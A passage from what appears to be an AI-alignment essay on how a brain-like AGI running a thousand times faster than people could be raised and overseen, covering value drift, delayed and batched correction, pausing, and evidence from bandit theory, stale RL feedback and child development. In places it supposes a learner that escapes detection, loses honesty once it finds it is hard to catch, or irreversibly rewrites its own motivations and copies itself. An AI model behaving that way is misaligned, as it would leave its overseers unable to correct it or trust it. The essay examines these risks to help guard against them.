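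If Byrnes is right that people gravitate toward whatever suits their drives, there is reason to expect values to drift steadily in a consistent direction. The drift could also accelerate. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes language-model agents whose behavior changes over long interactions without retraining. Their earlier output goes into a shared memory and influences what they do next, so small changes can lead to larger ones. Drift of this kind would grow faster than in either column of the table.

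However, the learner's drives may pull it back. If they undid 1% of any deviation each subjective day, random drift would level off at about seven times the daily change instead of reaching 32 times. This would help only if the drives pulled the learner toward the values its caregivers wanted, and they could equally hold it near other values.

At *s* = 1,000, a subjective day lasts 86 seconds, so a caregiver would have to check on the learner that often, day and night, to keep its drift at the level of a child who sees a parent once a day.

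### Corrections that overshoot

The first model assumes that the caregiver can put the learner right instantly. In practice, she responds to what it was doing some time ago, and a late correction can make things worse. A person in an unfamiliar shower turns up the hot tap, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded when the hot water arrives. The same thing can happen with behavior. The simplest equation for it, again as an illustration, is:

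*x′(t) = −k × x(t − d)*

Here *x* is how far the learner's behavior is from what the caregiver wants, and *x′* is how fast that distance is changing. The caregiver sees the behavior after a delay *d* and corrects it with strength *k*, both measured in the learner's subjective time. If *k* × *d* is less than π/2, or about 1.57, *x* shrinks toward zero. If it is more, each correction overshoots by more than the one before.

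Suppose the learner plays too roughly and its caregiver replies a day later. At *s* = 1,000, that delay is 2.7 subjective years. After the learner has become gentle, it keeps receiving corrections for its earlier roughness, which eventually make it timid. The caregiver then starts to see the timidity and corrects in the opposite direction.

The remedy in the model is to correct more gradually. 1/*k* is the time a correction would need to remove the whole deviation if it continued at its initial strength. The table shows the shortest such time that keeps the swings from growing at *s* = 1,000, and the shortest that avoids overshooting, which requires *k* × *d* to be at most about 0.37.

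| Caregiver's delay (clock) | Delay (subjective) | Shortest correction without growing swings | Shortest correction without overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 11 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 27 days | 113 days |
| 8 hours | 333 days | 212 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 7.4 years |

At the limit itself the swings never die away, so a caregiver who replies a day late needs some margin and would have to spread each correction over about two subjective years or more. The parent of an ordinary child, with the same delay, could spread it over less than a day. Gradual correction also allows more steady drift. If the learner's drives push it a little further from the caregiver's target every day while she pushes back, it settles at a distance of μ ÷ *k* from that target. With corrections spread over two years, it would stay about two years'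 worth of drift away for as long as the push continued.

Real caregivers can compensate for delay in ways this equation leaves out. A mother who knows that her advice is late can allow for the advice she has already sent. She can also date her advice, so that the learner can disregard criticism of a habit it gave up long ago. Control engineers handle delays in a similar way, by predicting a machine's present state from its past. This works when they have a good model of how the machine changes, but the caregivers of the first brain-like AGI wouldn't have such a model.

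### Digital children in a hothouse

No experiment has left minds of this kind alone at high speed, but Chiang (2010) describes a fictional case in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*. A company breeds digital beings called digients and sells them as talking pets. It runs newborn digients in a "hothouse", where they live through their first few subjective months in about a week, learning to see and to move their limbs. It then runs them in real time, because they are ready to learn language and social life from human trainers.

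Later in the story, researchers test whether digients could build a civilization by themselves. They put copies that can already read on private islands with libraries of books and software, and run the islands at hothouse speed. Every population goes feral, though not violent. At first the digients keep up their old routines, reading when it's time for school and going to the playground. With nobody to reinforce the routines, they gradually abandon them and lose their skills. The researchers then add hardships and automated incentives. A few of the new populations avoid going feral, but none makes any progress toward technology.

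The researchers conclude that the digients' genome lacks something. Derek, who is raising two digients at home, blames the researchers instead, because he thinks a mind needs "cultivation by other minds".

Another company breeds digients that software can teach with hardly any human contact. It selects for asocial and obsessive personalities and discards most of the digients as too disturbed. The few it keeps will study happily at high speed for weeks of subjective time without going feral. One, Drayta, is excellent at logic puzzles but can't talk about anything else. Another, Andro, is a capable personal assistant who will work only for the man who trained him. A firm tries out copies of Andro with new owners, but even a filter that makes each owner look and sound like the original trainer fools the copies for only a couple of hours.

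The islands in Chiang's story fail because he wrote it that way, so unlike Vaid's networks, they provide no evidence about what would happen. His hothouse is also much slower than the working example, with a speed ratio somewhere above ten.

The story can make a vague worry specific enough to argue about. Derek and the researchers disagree, as Byrnes and Viteri do, about how much comes from the learner's design and how much from its upbringing. The failed islands fit both explanations. To separate them, the researchers would have had to raise the same genome at the same speed, with and without human company. The story also prompts a comparison with real children. Byrnes points out that small groups of people can invent a grammatical language from scratch, so a group of young minds doesn't always need adults to build something complicated, though it may build something the adults wouldn't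 have chosen.

The asocial digients illustrate a trade-off that real developers could face. Byrnes worries that teams insisting on thousands of hours of live contact will lose to teams that have persuaded themselves it is unnecessary. A developer under that pressure could choose AIs that cope well with being alone, and might not notice until later that they do so because they don't care much about anyone.

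A smaller episode in the story resembles steady drift. A customer's digient becomes disobedient, so she restores it from a copy saved a few weeks earlier. It becomes disobedient again. She restores it a second time, and it takes slightly longer to become disobedient. If a change comes from the learner's drives rather than an unlucky experience, restoring an earlier state only postpones it.

### When childhood is over

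An upbringing at *s* = 1,000 lasts only 6.6 days, so even if it goes well, people have hardly any time to find that out. A two-hour interview with the grown learner takes 83 days of its life. Unless the developers paused it, the learner would age 82 years while a panel of experts spent a month studying it and writing a report, and the report would describe a much younger learner.

A learner that is a speed superintelligence as a child, in Bostrom's sense of a mind like ours but faster, will still be one as an adult. A person who lives to 80 spends more than a fifth of that life growing up. After one clock year of adulthood, the learner has lived for 1,018 subjective years, and its childhood makes up less than 2% of them.

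This strengthens Byrnes's argument against relying on childhood at all. Parents can often shape what a child does while the child lives at home, but after moving to a distant city, the child frequently finds that other beliefs and habits suit it better. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its developers released it. Byrnes therefore suggests, as a starting point, mostly forgetting about the childhood environment. In the long run, an AGI will settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting work best for it in the real world, given its reward function.

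Byrnes then gives several reasons why this is too simple. People might all settle into whichever culture suited them, wherever they had grown up, if they had unlimited time and experience of other cultures, but time is limited, and he expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly. An AGI could also change itself permanently more easily than a person can, because code is easier to alter than a brain, and this could fix whatever it wanted at the time. Its childhood might also be unlike any human one, so evidence that the effects of childhood fade in humans may not apply.

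Which side of this argument is stronger depends on the learner's subjective age when it does something irreversible. If it rewrites its own motivations on the eighth day after its birth, it has been an adult for less than four subjective years and would probably fix values close to the ones it grew up with. If it waits a clock year, it would fix the values of a thousand-year-old. A higher speed ratio gives the learner more subjective life before any given calendar date, which favors Byrnes's first argument. It also lets the learner gain the ability to rewrite itself within days of leaving its caregivers, which favors his second.

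Approval Reward could affect which values a learner chose to keep. According to Byrnes, the desires people would strengthen in themselves if they could are mostly the ones their friends and idols admire. A learner that still looked up to its caregivers might therefore lock in their values, while one that had spent most of its life among fast peers would be more likely to lock in its peers' values.

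The learner's growing power could also weaken its caregivers' influence. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue thinks that Approval Reward keeps people cooperative because they have roughly equal power and could catch and shame one another. A learner at *s* = 1,000 has 17 minutes to prepare for each second of questioning, so it would soon learn that it is hard to catch. If it was honest because it feared exposure, that fear would fade with practice.

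It may be fine for a learner's values to change after childhood. Parents don't usually hope that their children will think at 50 exactly as they did at 18. Byrnes suggested that people might give AIs good social and moral drives and then accept what they came to want, much as each generation leaves the world to the next without knowing what it will do. A critic replied that people can do this only because later generations have been able to repair earlier mistakes. With a fast AI, a mistake could become permanent before the humans around it had finished discussing the first signs of trouble, so there might be no chance to repair it.

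### A fast mind in a slow world

The best argument that this exaggerates the danger is that a fast mind would still have to act in a slow world, a limit Amodei described for powerful AI in general. A learner that wants to build a factory has to wait for permits, deliveries and concrete, and people can watch each stage and raise objections. On this view, the learner may think faster than people but still acts at human speed, so caregivers have about as long to react as they would with a human adult.

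This is largely right about factories. It also means that a learner that works among people would keep meeting them after its childhood, and would get some real approval and disapproval to correct what it imagines. Its ordinary computers would feel slow too. A program that takes a minute to compile would keep it waiting almost 17 subjective hours.

But the learner's values drift while it waits. If a delivery takes two days, the learner ages five and a half years between placing the order and signing for it. The slow world limits how much the learner can do in each clock day, but it also lengthens the time the learner lives through between human contacts. People watching its actions would see a reasonable order followed by a reasonable delivery, and couldn't tell how much its reasons had changed in between.

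The learner would also probably spend its time on things that don't involve waiting, such as thinking, writing, or talking to other fast learners. If it took a subjective year to write a book, it would finish one about every nine hours, faster than a caregiver could read them. It could also quickly change its own code, copy itself, or send a message it couldn't take back. The slowness of the outside world is therefore a poor safeguard against the acts Byrnes worries about. It would protect people better if developers kept the learner from altering its own motivations, so that anything permanent it did had to go through slower channels where someone could intervene.

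## Slowing or pausing the learner to match its caregivers

Developers control the machine, so they can lower *s* whenever they like and run the learner below the hardware's top speed. At *s* = 1, a caregiver's reply takes as long for the learner as it does for her.

Engineers could slow or pause the learner in three ways. The simplest is to run it at human speed all the time, so that it grows up over about 20 years. Another is to run it fast while it is alone and slow it to human speed whenever a person is with it. Or they could keep it fast throughout but pause it whenever it is waiting for a reply. With pausing, the learner speaks and then stops while the caregiver listens to a slowed recording, thinks and answers. Engineers then play her answer back at the learner's speed, and the learner carries on as if she had replied at once.

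Pausing a learner frequently has much the same effect as slowing it. If engineers ran a learner at *s* = 1,000 for a ten-thousandth of a second in every tenth of a second, it would average human speed and see the caregiver's face move in small jumps. Pausing differs more from slowing the longer the learner runs between pauses. If it stops only at the end of a turn, it gets through a three-second sentence in three milliseconds, so the caregiver can't nod, frown or interrupt along the way.

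### Chatbots already pause

Chatbots built on language models already follow the pausing schedule. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, divide a chatbot's operation into an active state, in which it reads a message and writes a reply, and a standby state, in which it waits without computing anything. The model therefore doesn't experience the wait, whether the user takes two seconds or two weeks to answer. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) suggests that one possible "self" for such a system belongs to a single conversation and "lies dormant in the gaps between user interactions".

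The model also can't determine how long the gap was. Message length is a poor guide because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a user might spend minutes on a few words or paste in a long passage in a second. Developers can supply the missing information, as in one experiment in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), where a note before each message gave the date, the time and how many minutes had passed. Such information helps models to some extent. When Wang and colleagues tested six models on which of two replies had taken longer to write, five did better with timestamps than without them. A paused learner would need similar notes. Otherwise it might treat a conversation with overnight breaks as continuous.

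*Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed* (2024) describes ordinary chatbots as waiting for the user to finish and then giving a reply the user can't interrupt. Its method lets a language model join a live conversation, and needs about 20 tokens a second for speech. Kimi K2.6 reached about 50 times that speed on Cerebras chips in 2026, so a fast model could talk with a person in real time using a small part of its capacity.

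A brain-like learner would be harder to pause than a chatbot, because engineers would have to freeze its changing connections, its working memory and its eligibility traces. If they managed this, the traces would not fade during the pause. The caregiver could take a second or a whole morning to respond, and the learner would not have done anything else in the meantime.

However, to pause the learner until a caregiver responds, someone has to know that a response is coming before the learner moves on. That is easy when the learner has just asked a question. But if it has just snatched a toy, it will have moved on before the caregiver notices, so engineers would have to rewind it as well as pause it.

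*Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021) describes a system that let a human teacher pause and rewind a program as it learned the arcade game *Frogger*. The teacher could go back through up to 50 recent moments, choose one, and take control from there. Rewinding restored the program's weights as well as the state of the game. Forty-nine college students each taught for at most ten minutes, after which the programs practiced alone. These programs reached an average score of 40.96, compared with 26.38 for programs that had no teacher. Programs with computer teachers scored between 41.78 and 44.80, but those teachers stayed for the entire training.

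So pausing let slow teachers teach a fast learner at the right moments. It didn't give them more time or patience, and Burn and colleagues doubt that people would sit through a program's whole training. The students were also giving the learner information, by showing the frog where to go. The game's score kept guiding the program after they left, but an AGI growing up among people would have no such score.

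The programs that were doing best when their teachers left finished with lower scores than the rest, 39.27 compared with 42.22. This should worry anyone who plans to inspect a learner at the end of its upbringing. Burn and colleagues suggest that the apparently worse teachers had encouraged more exploration, which helped the programs later.

### Caregiver hours set the limit

Slowing or pausing the learner doesn't give its caregivers more hours in the day. Even if the learner composes its half of an hour-long conversation in two seconds, the caregiver still needs half an hour to listen to it.

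We can work out what this costs. Let *L* be the number of hours in the learner's childhood, counted in subjective time, and *H* the number of those hours that it spends in live interaction. The *H* hours pass at human speed, and the rest pass *s* times faster:

*clock time = H + (L − H) ÷ s*

Twenty years is 175,200 hours. Byrnes discusses a training procedure with thousands of hours of live interaction, so suppose that *H* is 5,000. At *s* = 1,000:

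*5,000 + 170,200 ÷ 1,000 = about 5,170 hours*

With caregivers working in shifts around the clock, that comes to 215 days, and interaction takes up 97% of it. A learner that never had to slow down would finish in 175 hours, or just over a week. The table covers other speeds.

| Speed ratio when alone | Clock time for the childhood | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 8 |
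| 100 | 279 days | 26 |
| 1,000 | 215 days | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 208 days | 35 |

Hardware a thousand times faster than in the working example would save only a week. No hardware could raise the overall speedup above *L* ÷ *H*, which is about 35 here. This is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. The part of a job that has to run at the old speed limits how much faster the whole job can get.

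The result therefore depends much more on *H* than on *s*. Five thousand hours gives the learner only 41 minutes of company per subjective day. A parent who spent eight hours a day with a child for 20 years would put in 58,400 hours. That much contact would take 6.7 years around the clock, so the speedup could never exceed three.

Still, 41 minutes a day is very different from an absence of 333 days. The caregiver could spend 41 minutes with the learner, wait 84 seconds while it lived through the rest of its day, and then return. If developers paused the learner whenever no caregiver was on duty, it would never go more than a subjective day without seeing one. With one eight-hour shift a day, its childhood would then stretch to about 646 days. The learner would still spend 97% of its life alone or with its peers, so its values could drift, but a caregiver would have a chance to notice the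 drift every subjective day.

If developers slow one learner but leave its playmates fast, the playmates live through most of a month while it has a 41-minute talk with the caregiver. To avoid this, developers would have to slow or pause the whole nursery together.

### Competing with developers who don't wait

The competitive disadvantage that worries Byrnes could be large. In the 215 days that a careful team needs for one childhood, a team that skipped live interaction could complete 29 in a row. This matters because developers may need many attempts to get an AGI that works at all, and they learn from each attempt what to change in the next.

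The caregivers' wages are a minor part of the problem compared with the lost time, which a careful team can't easily buy back. At $50 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $250,000, a small fraction of the more than $1 billion that McCaleb has committed to brain-inspired AGI.

Byrnes's suggestion of parallel conversations is a partial answer. With ten copies, the hours of interaction fall to a tenth:

*5,000 ÷ 10 + 170,200 ÷ 1,000 = about 670 hours*

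This assumes that engineers can merge what the copies learn. The childhood would then take 28 days, and a rival could complete fewer than four childhoods in that time instead of 29. The caregivers would still work 5,000 hours between them. With 100 copies, the childhood would take about nine days, but each copy would spend only 50 hours with caregivers. That may be enough to learn what people think about snatching, but it seems very little time to grow attached to anyone.

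Slowing the learner also leaves fast hardware mostly idle, although this may waste less than it seems. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning about the cost of running emulated human minds. A mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but roughly the same amount of memory, so slowing it down saves computing power but not memory. Hanson estimated that memory would become the main cost only at a millionth of human speed or less. On his figures, slowing a learner from *s* = 1,000 to *s* = 1 would cut its cost per clock hour to close to a thousandth, provided the developers could use the spare computing power for something else.

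That would be difficult on chips like those from Cerebras, because the learner's weights would take up the same amount of memory however slowly it ran. Developers could move the learner to cheap storage overnight, but probably not between sentences in a conversation. It might be better to keep some slower machines for time with caregivers and move the learner to them whenever a caregiver arrived.

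They could also try to use the caregivers' time where it would help most. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, had 60 people train virtual dogs to follow commands, such as taking a blue chair to a purple room, by rewarding and punishing their moves. One dog took a step every half second and another every two seconds. A third varied its pace between these limits, slowing down when it was unsure what to do. Trainers gave the third dog more explicit feedback when it was moving slowly, and one of them reported feeling less stressed. The third dog learned in less time than the slow dog and in fewer steps than the fast one, with no significant loss of accuracy. But of the trainers who had a preference, 73% preferred a constant speed, mostly because they found the dog easier to predict or control.

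An AGI could do something similar. It would run fast when alone, and when it wasn't sure what a caregiver would think, it would pause until she was free. This would work well when the AGI noticed that it was unsure. It would fail when the AGI wrongly assumed that the caregiver felt as it did, which Byrnes's account makes likely, because the AGI would be confident and wouldn't pause.

### Whose time counts

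Nobody can yet tell whether the learner is conscious, but if it is, developers would also have to consider how each schedule treats it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) state a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, without arguing for it. The principle holds that when the duration of an experience matters morally, the subjective duration is what counts. They illustrate the issue with an emulated person sentenced to four years in prison, which could mean thousands of subjective years if the sentence is measured by the clock, or a couple of days by the clock if it is measured in subjective time. They also suggest that people who create an artificial mind may have special duties to it, as parents do to their children.

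On this principle, a learner left running by itself at *s* = 1,000 while its caregiver sleeps for the night is alone for most of a year. The upbringing approach makes this worse than for most machines, because the social drives that make company pleasant could also make a year without it miserable. Fast playmates might help, but they would be as young as the learner and would also be waiting for an adult.

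Pausing avoids this harm, since a learner that isn't running has no experiences. Tomasik (2011) argues in *Sentience and clock speed* that if a happy experience consists of 20 steps of computation, those steps matter equally however fast a computer runs them. By the same reasoning, pausing the learner overnight adds nothing to its loneliness, and slowing it down for a conversation makes the conversation neither better nor worse for the learner.

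Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, disputes that subjective time is what counts. He considers a woman whose brain activity is recorded throughout her life and later simulated at different speeds, with one simulation finishing within an hour and another taking decades. He thinks it is a mistake to conclude, as many people feel we must, that all the simulated lives contain the same amount of pleasure and pain because they feel the same from the inside. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and then the same mind feeling it for two. The mind could not tell at any moment which experience it was having, yet the longer one seems worse. He also argues that the best theories of what makes time feel long, such as thoughts racing ahead of outside events, give no reason why a pain should be worse for feeling longer.

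If clock time counts instead, the learner's night alone lasts only eight hours. Slowing the learner could even do harm, because a subjective hour of distress lasts 3.6 seconds at *s* = 1,000 but a full hour at human speed. A caregiver who slowed an upset learner down to comfort it would prolong its distress. But Mogensen is writing about how long a pleasant or unpleasant sensation lasts. On either view, a learner left running alone also misses 333 subjective days of care and forms habits without it, so pausing it overnight is the better choice.

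### Growing up at a human pace

Slowing the learner while a caregiver is present preserves all three jobs of guidance, including the formative one. The learner sees the caregiver's frown soon enough to connect it with the snatch and to recognize that she is responding to it. Nobody has to redesign the learning algorithm or replay old footage to the learner.

Once the learner can talk, pausing it at the end of each turn works nearly as well as slowing it down. Pausing suits a younger learner less, because babies and their mothers don't wait for each other to finish. Developers might want to use most of their slowed-down hours in these early years, when delays do the most damage. Eight hours of company a day for the first four years would take 11,680 hours, more than twice the total in the example.

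A learner raised this way could get a shock when it grew up. Under constant human speed or consistent pausing, it would never have waited more than a moment for a person. If its developers then ran it at *s* = 1,000 among people, its friends would suddenly seem almost motionless. A much smaller change upset the babies who saw replays of their mothers. Developers could keep slowing the learner around people for the rest of its life, but then customers wouldn't get the speed they were paying for.

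A developer far ahead of its rivals could raise a learner slowly without losing its lead. Others would probably need a rule that bound everyone, and Byrnes expects competition to weaken safeguards that keep people involved and slow an AGI down. Governments could require a minimum number of live hours or limit *s* during childhood. Inspectors could check a log of hours fairly easily, but they couldn't tell from it whether the caregivers had been any good. They would also need continuous records of what the hardware was running, because at *s* = 1,000 the week between two visits would be long enough for a developer to put a learner through an entire childhood without people.

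## Giving guidance in batches

If slowing the learner down is impractical, developers could let it run and use batched guidance, which means collecting the caregiver's feedback over a stretch of the learner's life and delivering it together later. The caregiver might spend a working day reviewing recordings of that period, marking what pleased or troubled her and commenting briefly on each episode. Engineers would then play her comments to the learner at its own speed.

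Batching has some advantages. A caregiver who doesn't have to react within a second can think, ask a colleague, and delete a comment she made in a bad mood. She also knows how things turned out. When the learner and its playmates set up their trading scheme, nobody could have known whether it would be fair, but a caregiver looking back might see that it left one playmate with nothing. But guidance comes late and rarely. If the caregiver delivers a batch every clock day, a learner at *s* = 1,000 gets one every 2.7 subjective years, or about six in its whole childhood.

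### How few rounds can be enough

Six rounds of feedback are plenty for some learning problems. The simplest is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, each with an unknown average payout, and has to find the best one while losing as little as possible on the others. In the batched version, the gambler plays many times in each round and sees the results only when the round ends.

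Clinical trials treat patients in batches because doctors can't wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) analyzes trials with two treatments. In its method, the doctors give each treatment to half of the first batch. If one treatment comes out ahead by more than chance could explain, all later patients get it. If not, the doctors split the next batch equally too. In the last batch, they use whichever treatment has the better average, since no later patients could benefit from more testing.

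Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options, *K*. After each batch, their learner drops every option that trails the best one by more than:

*√(γ × log(T × K) ÷ n)*

Here *T* is the total number of choices, *n* is how many times the learner has tried each remaining option, and γ sets how cautious the learner is. As evidence builds up, a smaller gap is enough to rule an option out.

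Both teams measure success by regret, which is the reward the learner would have earned by always choosing the best option minus the reward it actually earned. With *M* batches, and leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the learner can keep its regret down to about:

*regret ≈ √K × T^(1 ÷ (2 − 2^(1 − M)))*

The table shows what this means for a million choices.

| Number of batches | Regret, compared with feedback after every choice |
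|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | 10 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 1.25 times |

The number of batches needed to come close to continuous feedback grows only as log log *T*, where *T* is the number of choices. With base-2 logarithms, log log *T* is 4.3 for a million choices and 4.8 for 284 million, which is about how many a learner would make if it made one every two subjective seconds for 18 years. Gao and colleagues also proved that no method can do this with substantially fewer batches, and that letting the learner adjust the batch sizes as it goes hardly helps.

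A stricter standard requires the learner to do as well as possible whenever one option is clearly better than the rest. This takes more rounds, but *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a number proportional to log *T* is enough. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that log log *T* is again enough when the options share features, so that trying one also gives the learner information about similar ones.

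The best schedule starts with a short batch and makes each later one much longer. With three batches, the learner in our example would get its first feedback after a day and a half of subjective time and its second after 13 months. The caregiver would respond after about two minutes of her own time and again after ten hours, and then leave the learner alone for the remaining six days of its childhood.

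Nobody would raise a child like that, because the proofs rest on assumptions that don't hold in childhood. One is that all the options are available from the start. A young learner can snatch or share, but it can't yet break a promise or run a trading scheme, and a method that stops exploring by age two won't learn what people think of those later actions.

The payoffs also have to stay the same. A caregiver may praise a four-year-old for admitting to a theft but expect a fourteen-year-old not to steal. If the best choice changes just after a batch arrives, the learner keeps making the wrong one until the next batch, so its losses grow with the time between batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* treats payoffs that an opponent can change as a separate problem. In the basic version, each result is also independent of earlier choices, but a playmate who has lost three toys reacts differently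 to losing a fourth.

The bandit's aims never change either. Doctors want patients to recover just as much at the end of a trial as at the beginning. But between batches, a brain-like learner might come to care less about approval, and then even accurate feedback would have little effect on it.

The gambler also eventually sees the result of every play. Batching reduces how often feedback arrives, but not how much of it there is. Somebody still has to examine every patient in a trial of a thousand, and a caregiver at *s* = 1,000 can examine only a tiny fraction of what the learner does.

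### Language models and stale feedback

Developers of language models have given guidance in batches for years. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. The programs did worse when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In *Pong*, one such program learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. By 2022 Anthropic was updating its models with fresh human feedback roughly once a week, and in 2023 Meta collected people's judgments for its Llama 2 models in weekly batches. Meta needed new judgments because its older ones were about replies the improved model no longer gave.

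A weekly round of guidance suits a model that doesn't change between rounds, but a learner at *s* = 1,000 could grow up before the next one.

More recent research measures how much stale feedback matters. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, something scores them, and a training program adjusts the model. To keep their chips busy, developers now often use asynchronous training, in which the model writes new answers while the training program is still working through old ones. An answer's staleness is the number of times the model has been updated between writing the answer and being trained on it.

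*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing staler answers slowed early training. It separates the staleness that builds up while the model is still writing an answer from the staleness added while the finished answer waits to be used. A caregiver's batch would have both kinds. If the trading scheme lasted five subjective months, its first deals would be five months old when it ended, before she had watched any of it.

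Moderate staleness is manageable with the right correction. *GAC* (2026) tested a model with eight billion weights on reasoning problems. The model scored 53.8% with fresh data. With data 16 updates old, it scored 53.7% using the paper's correction and four to five points less using other methods designed for stale data. At 32 updates, a standard training method with no correction collapsed. *COPC* (2026) kept training stable at 64 updates and ran 1.7 times faster than a version that waited for fresh data. Most of the other asynchronous methods it tested on a search task broke down late in training.

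Corrections of this kind usually start from a ratio:

*weight = chance of the act now ÷ chance of the act then*

Suppose the learner used to snatch half the toys it wanted and now snatches one in twenty. The ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, so a frown about the old snatching counts for only a tenth as much, because it criticizes a habit the learner has mostly given up. The ratio becomes unreliable when it is large. If the learner used to snatch one toy in a hundred and now snatches half of them, one old frown would count 50 times. Many methods therefore cap the ratio. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that such caps work well while the model has changed only a little, but that with very stale data they can hold the model close to an outdated and worse version of itself. No weighting can help with behavior the learner has only just started,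 because the batch contains no feedback about it.

*COPC* corrects for another effect of delay that applies to caregivers too. Training depends on how much better or worse an act was than expected, and the expectation also goes out of date. A caregiver might be delighted to see the learner share a toy for the first time. By the time the learner hears her praise, it may have been sharing for a year, and praise for something so ordinary could puzzle it or lower its standards.

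A brain-like learner would change continuously, so it would have no numbered updates to compare. If we counted one update per subjective minute, 64 would pass in less than four clock seconds and 480,000 in a caregiver's night. The two kinds of update could differ greatly in size, but the gap is so wide that these results give little reassurance about daily batches. The results also come from tasks with a fixed goal. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), which also finds that training gets less efficient as the delay grows, measures success on reasoning tests whose correct answers don't depend on what the model has come to care about.

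### Discipline after the event

Courts have to punish people long after the offense, so criminologists are interested in how delay affects punishment. Moffitt (1982), in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, reviewed laboratory research to see what it might mean for young offenders. In animals, punishment loses much of its effect as the delay grows from zero to five seconds. Punishment after longer delays suppressed behavior as well as immediate punishment did for the first hour, but afterward the animals punished late largely went back to what they had been doing. A caregiver who checked soon after delivering a batch of guidance might therefore wrongly think it had worked.

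A late punishment can discourage the wrong act, just as the late frown discouraged sharing. Moffitt describes a boy who steals a car, enjoys driving it, takes it down a busy street, gets caught, cooperates with the police officer and later pays a fine. He may learn to choose quieter roads and cooperate less next time.

Naming the act, as the father did with the bicycle, avoids some of this. Moffitt draws on the psychologist Justin Aronfreed, who studied punishment in children and also suggested describing the act when punishing it. In experiments, Aronfreed and others also found that a late punishment works better if someone warns the child about it at the time of the act.

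Engineers could use this with a fast learner. A program that recognized snatching could immediately signal to the learner that the caregiver would judge the episode in her next batch, though the learner would have to wait for her opinion.

Imagining disapproval may be enough in some cases. Moffitt cites a therapist who told a client who stole compulsively to imagine being caught and disgraced whenever he felt the urge. His thefts fell by 90% over the next ten months. This was a single client who presumably wanted to stop, but the result fits Byrnes's account of imagined approval. It also suggests that each batch could update the learner's idea of its caregiver as well as correct old acts, so that the person it imagined for the next 2.7 years would be more like the real one.

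The evidence from young children is mixed. *Effects of delayed time-out on problem behavior of preschool children* (2019) studied four preschoolers who hit people, broke things or ignored rules. Teachers and caregivers may not always be able to send a child to time-out immediately, so the researchers tested delaying it. All the children who got delayed time-outs misbehaved less, and three of the four seldom misbehaved even when the delay was 90 to 120 seconds. This is encouraging about children, but at *s* = 1,000, two subjective minutes last about an eighth of a clock second, which is too short for a human caregiver to respond.

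*Disciplining young children*, a review of research on reasoning with children, concludes that explanations and instructions usually don't change young children's problem behavior. This is a serious objection to relying on spoken comments in a batch. It doesn't contradict Aronfreed, who was describing words that accompany a punishment, while the review is about what words can do on their own. But it means that an explanation without felt disapproval would probably teach a young learner what the caregiver thinks without changing its behavior much. Meindl and Casey (2012), in *Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers*, describe various ways to make late punishment more effective and note that delays are common in practice.

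In adults, knowing which act brought the punishment seems to matter more than how soon the punishment followed. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, 167 people aged 17 to 32 played a game in which they earned points by clicking on two planets. Later, clicking on one planet could set off a cue connected with a punishment. Varying the time between the click and the cue made no significant difference to how well people avoided that planet. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* found that many people who kept choosing the punished action had never worked out that it caused the punishment. Measures of impulsivity and sensitivity to threat didn't explain who these people were.

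A caregiver can supply this missing knowledge by naming the act or showing a recording of it. If the learner is old enough to recognize itself in the recording, a batch of named episodes, each with the caregiver's actual reaction, could reinforce behavior reasonably well. The batch would still have to work against habits that had been rewarded many times. Moffitt notes that punishment suppresses a behavior less when the behavior has brought large, frequent and immediate rewards and continues to bring them.

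### Parents who are seldom home

In many poorer countries, some parents move to a city or abroad for work, leave their children with relatives and see them only occasionally. *Health impacts of parental migration on left-behind children and adolescents* (Fellmeth, Rose-Clarke and colleagues, 2018) combined research on children with at least one parent who had moved away for six months or more. For a learner at *s* = 1,000, a caregiver's absence reaches six months after about four hours and 23 minutes of the caregiver's time.

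The review covered 111 studies and 264,967 children, of whom 106,167 had a migrant parent. These children were 52% more likely than others to be depressed, 85% more likely to have an anxiety disorder and 70% more likely to have thought about suicide. They also used alcohol or drugs somewhat more.

Conduct disorder, a pattern of aggression, deceit and serious rule-breaking, is the review's closest measure of values. Children with migrant parents had slightly more symptoms, by 0.16 of a standard deviation. They were 16% more likely to have enough symptoms for the disorder, but the uncertainty ranged from 12% less likely to 52% more likely, so there may be no difference. Their parents' absence seems to have made many of these children unhappy, but not much more cruel or dishonest.

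We can't be sure that absence caused the unhappiness. In 101 of the 111 studies, researchers looked at the children only once, so they couldn't tell whether the children had been doing worse before their parents left. Families that send a parent away may be poorer or have other troubles. Only 15 studies reported results adjusted for such differences, and Fellmeth and colleagues combined the unadjusted results. Ninety-one studies came from China, and 43% of all 111 had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least five counts. Money sent home could also have hidden some of the harm, although *The Impact of Childhood Left-Behind Experience on the Mental Health*, which studied Chinese college freshmen, holds that extra income doesn't make up for what these children lose.

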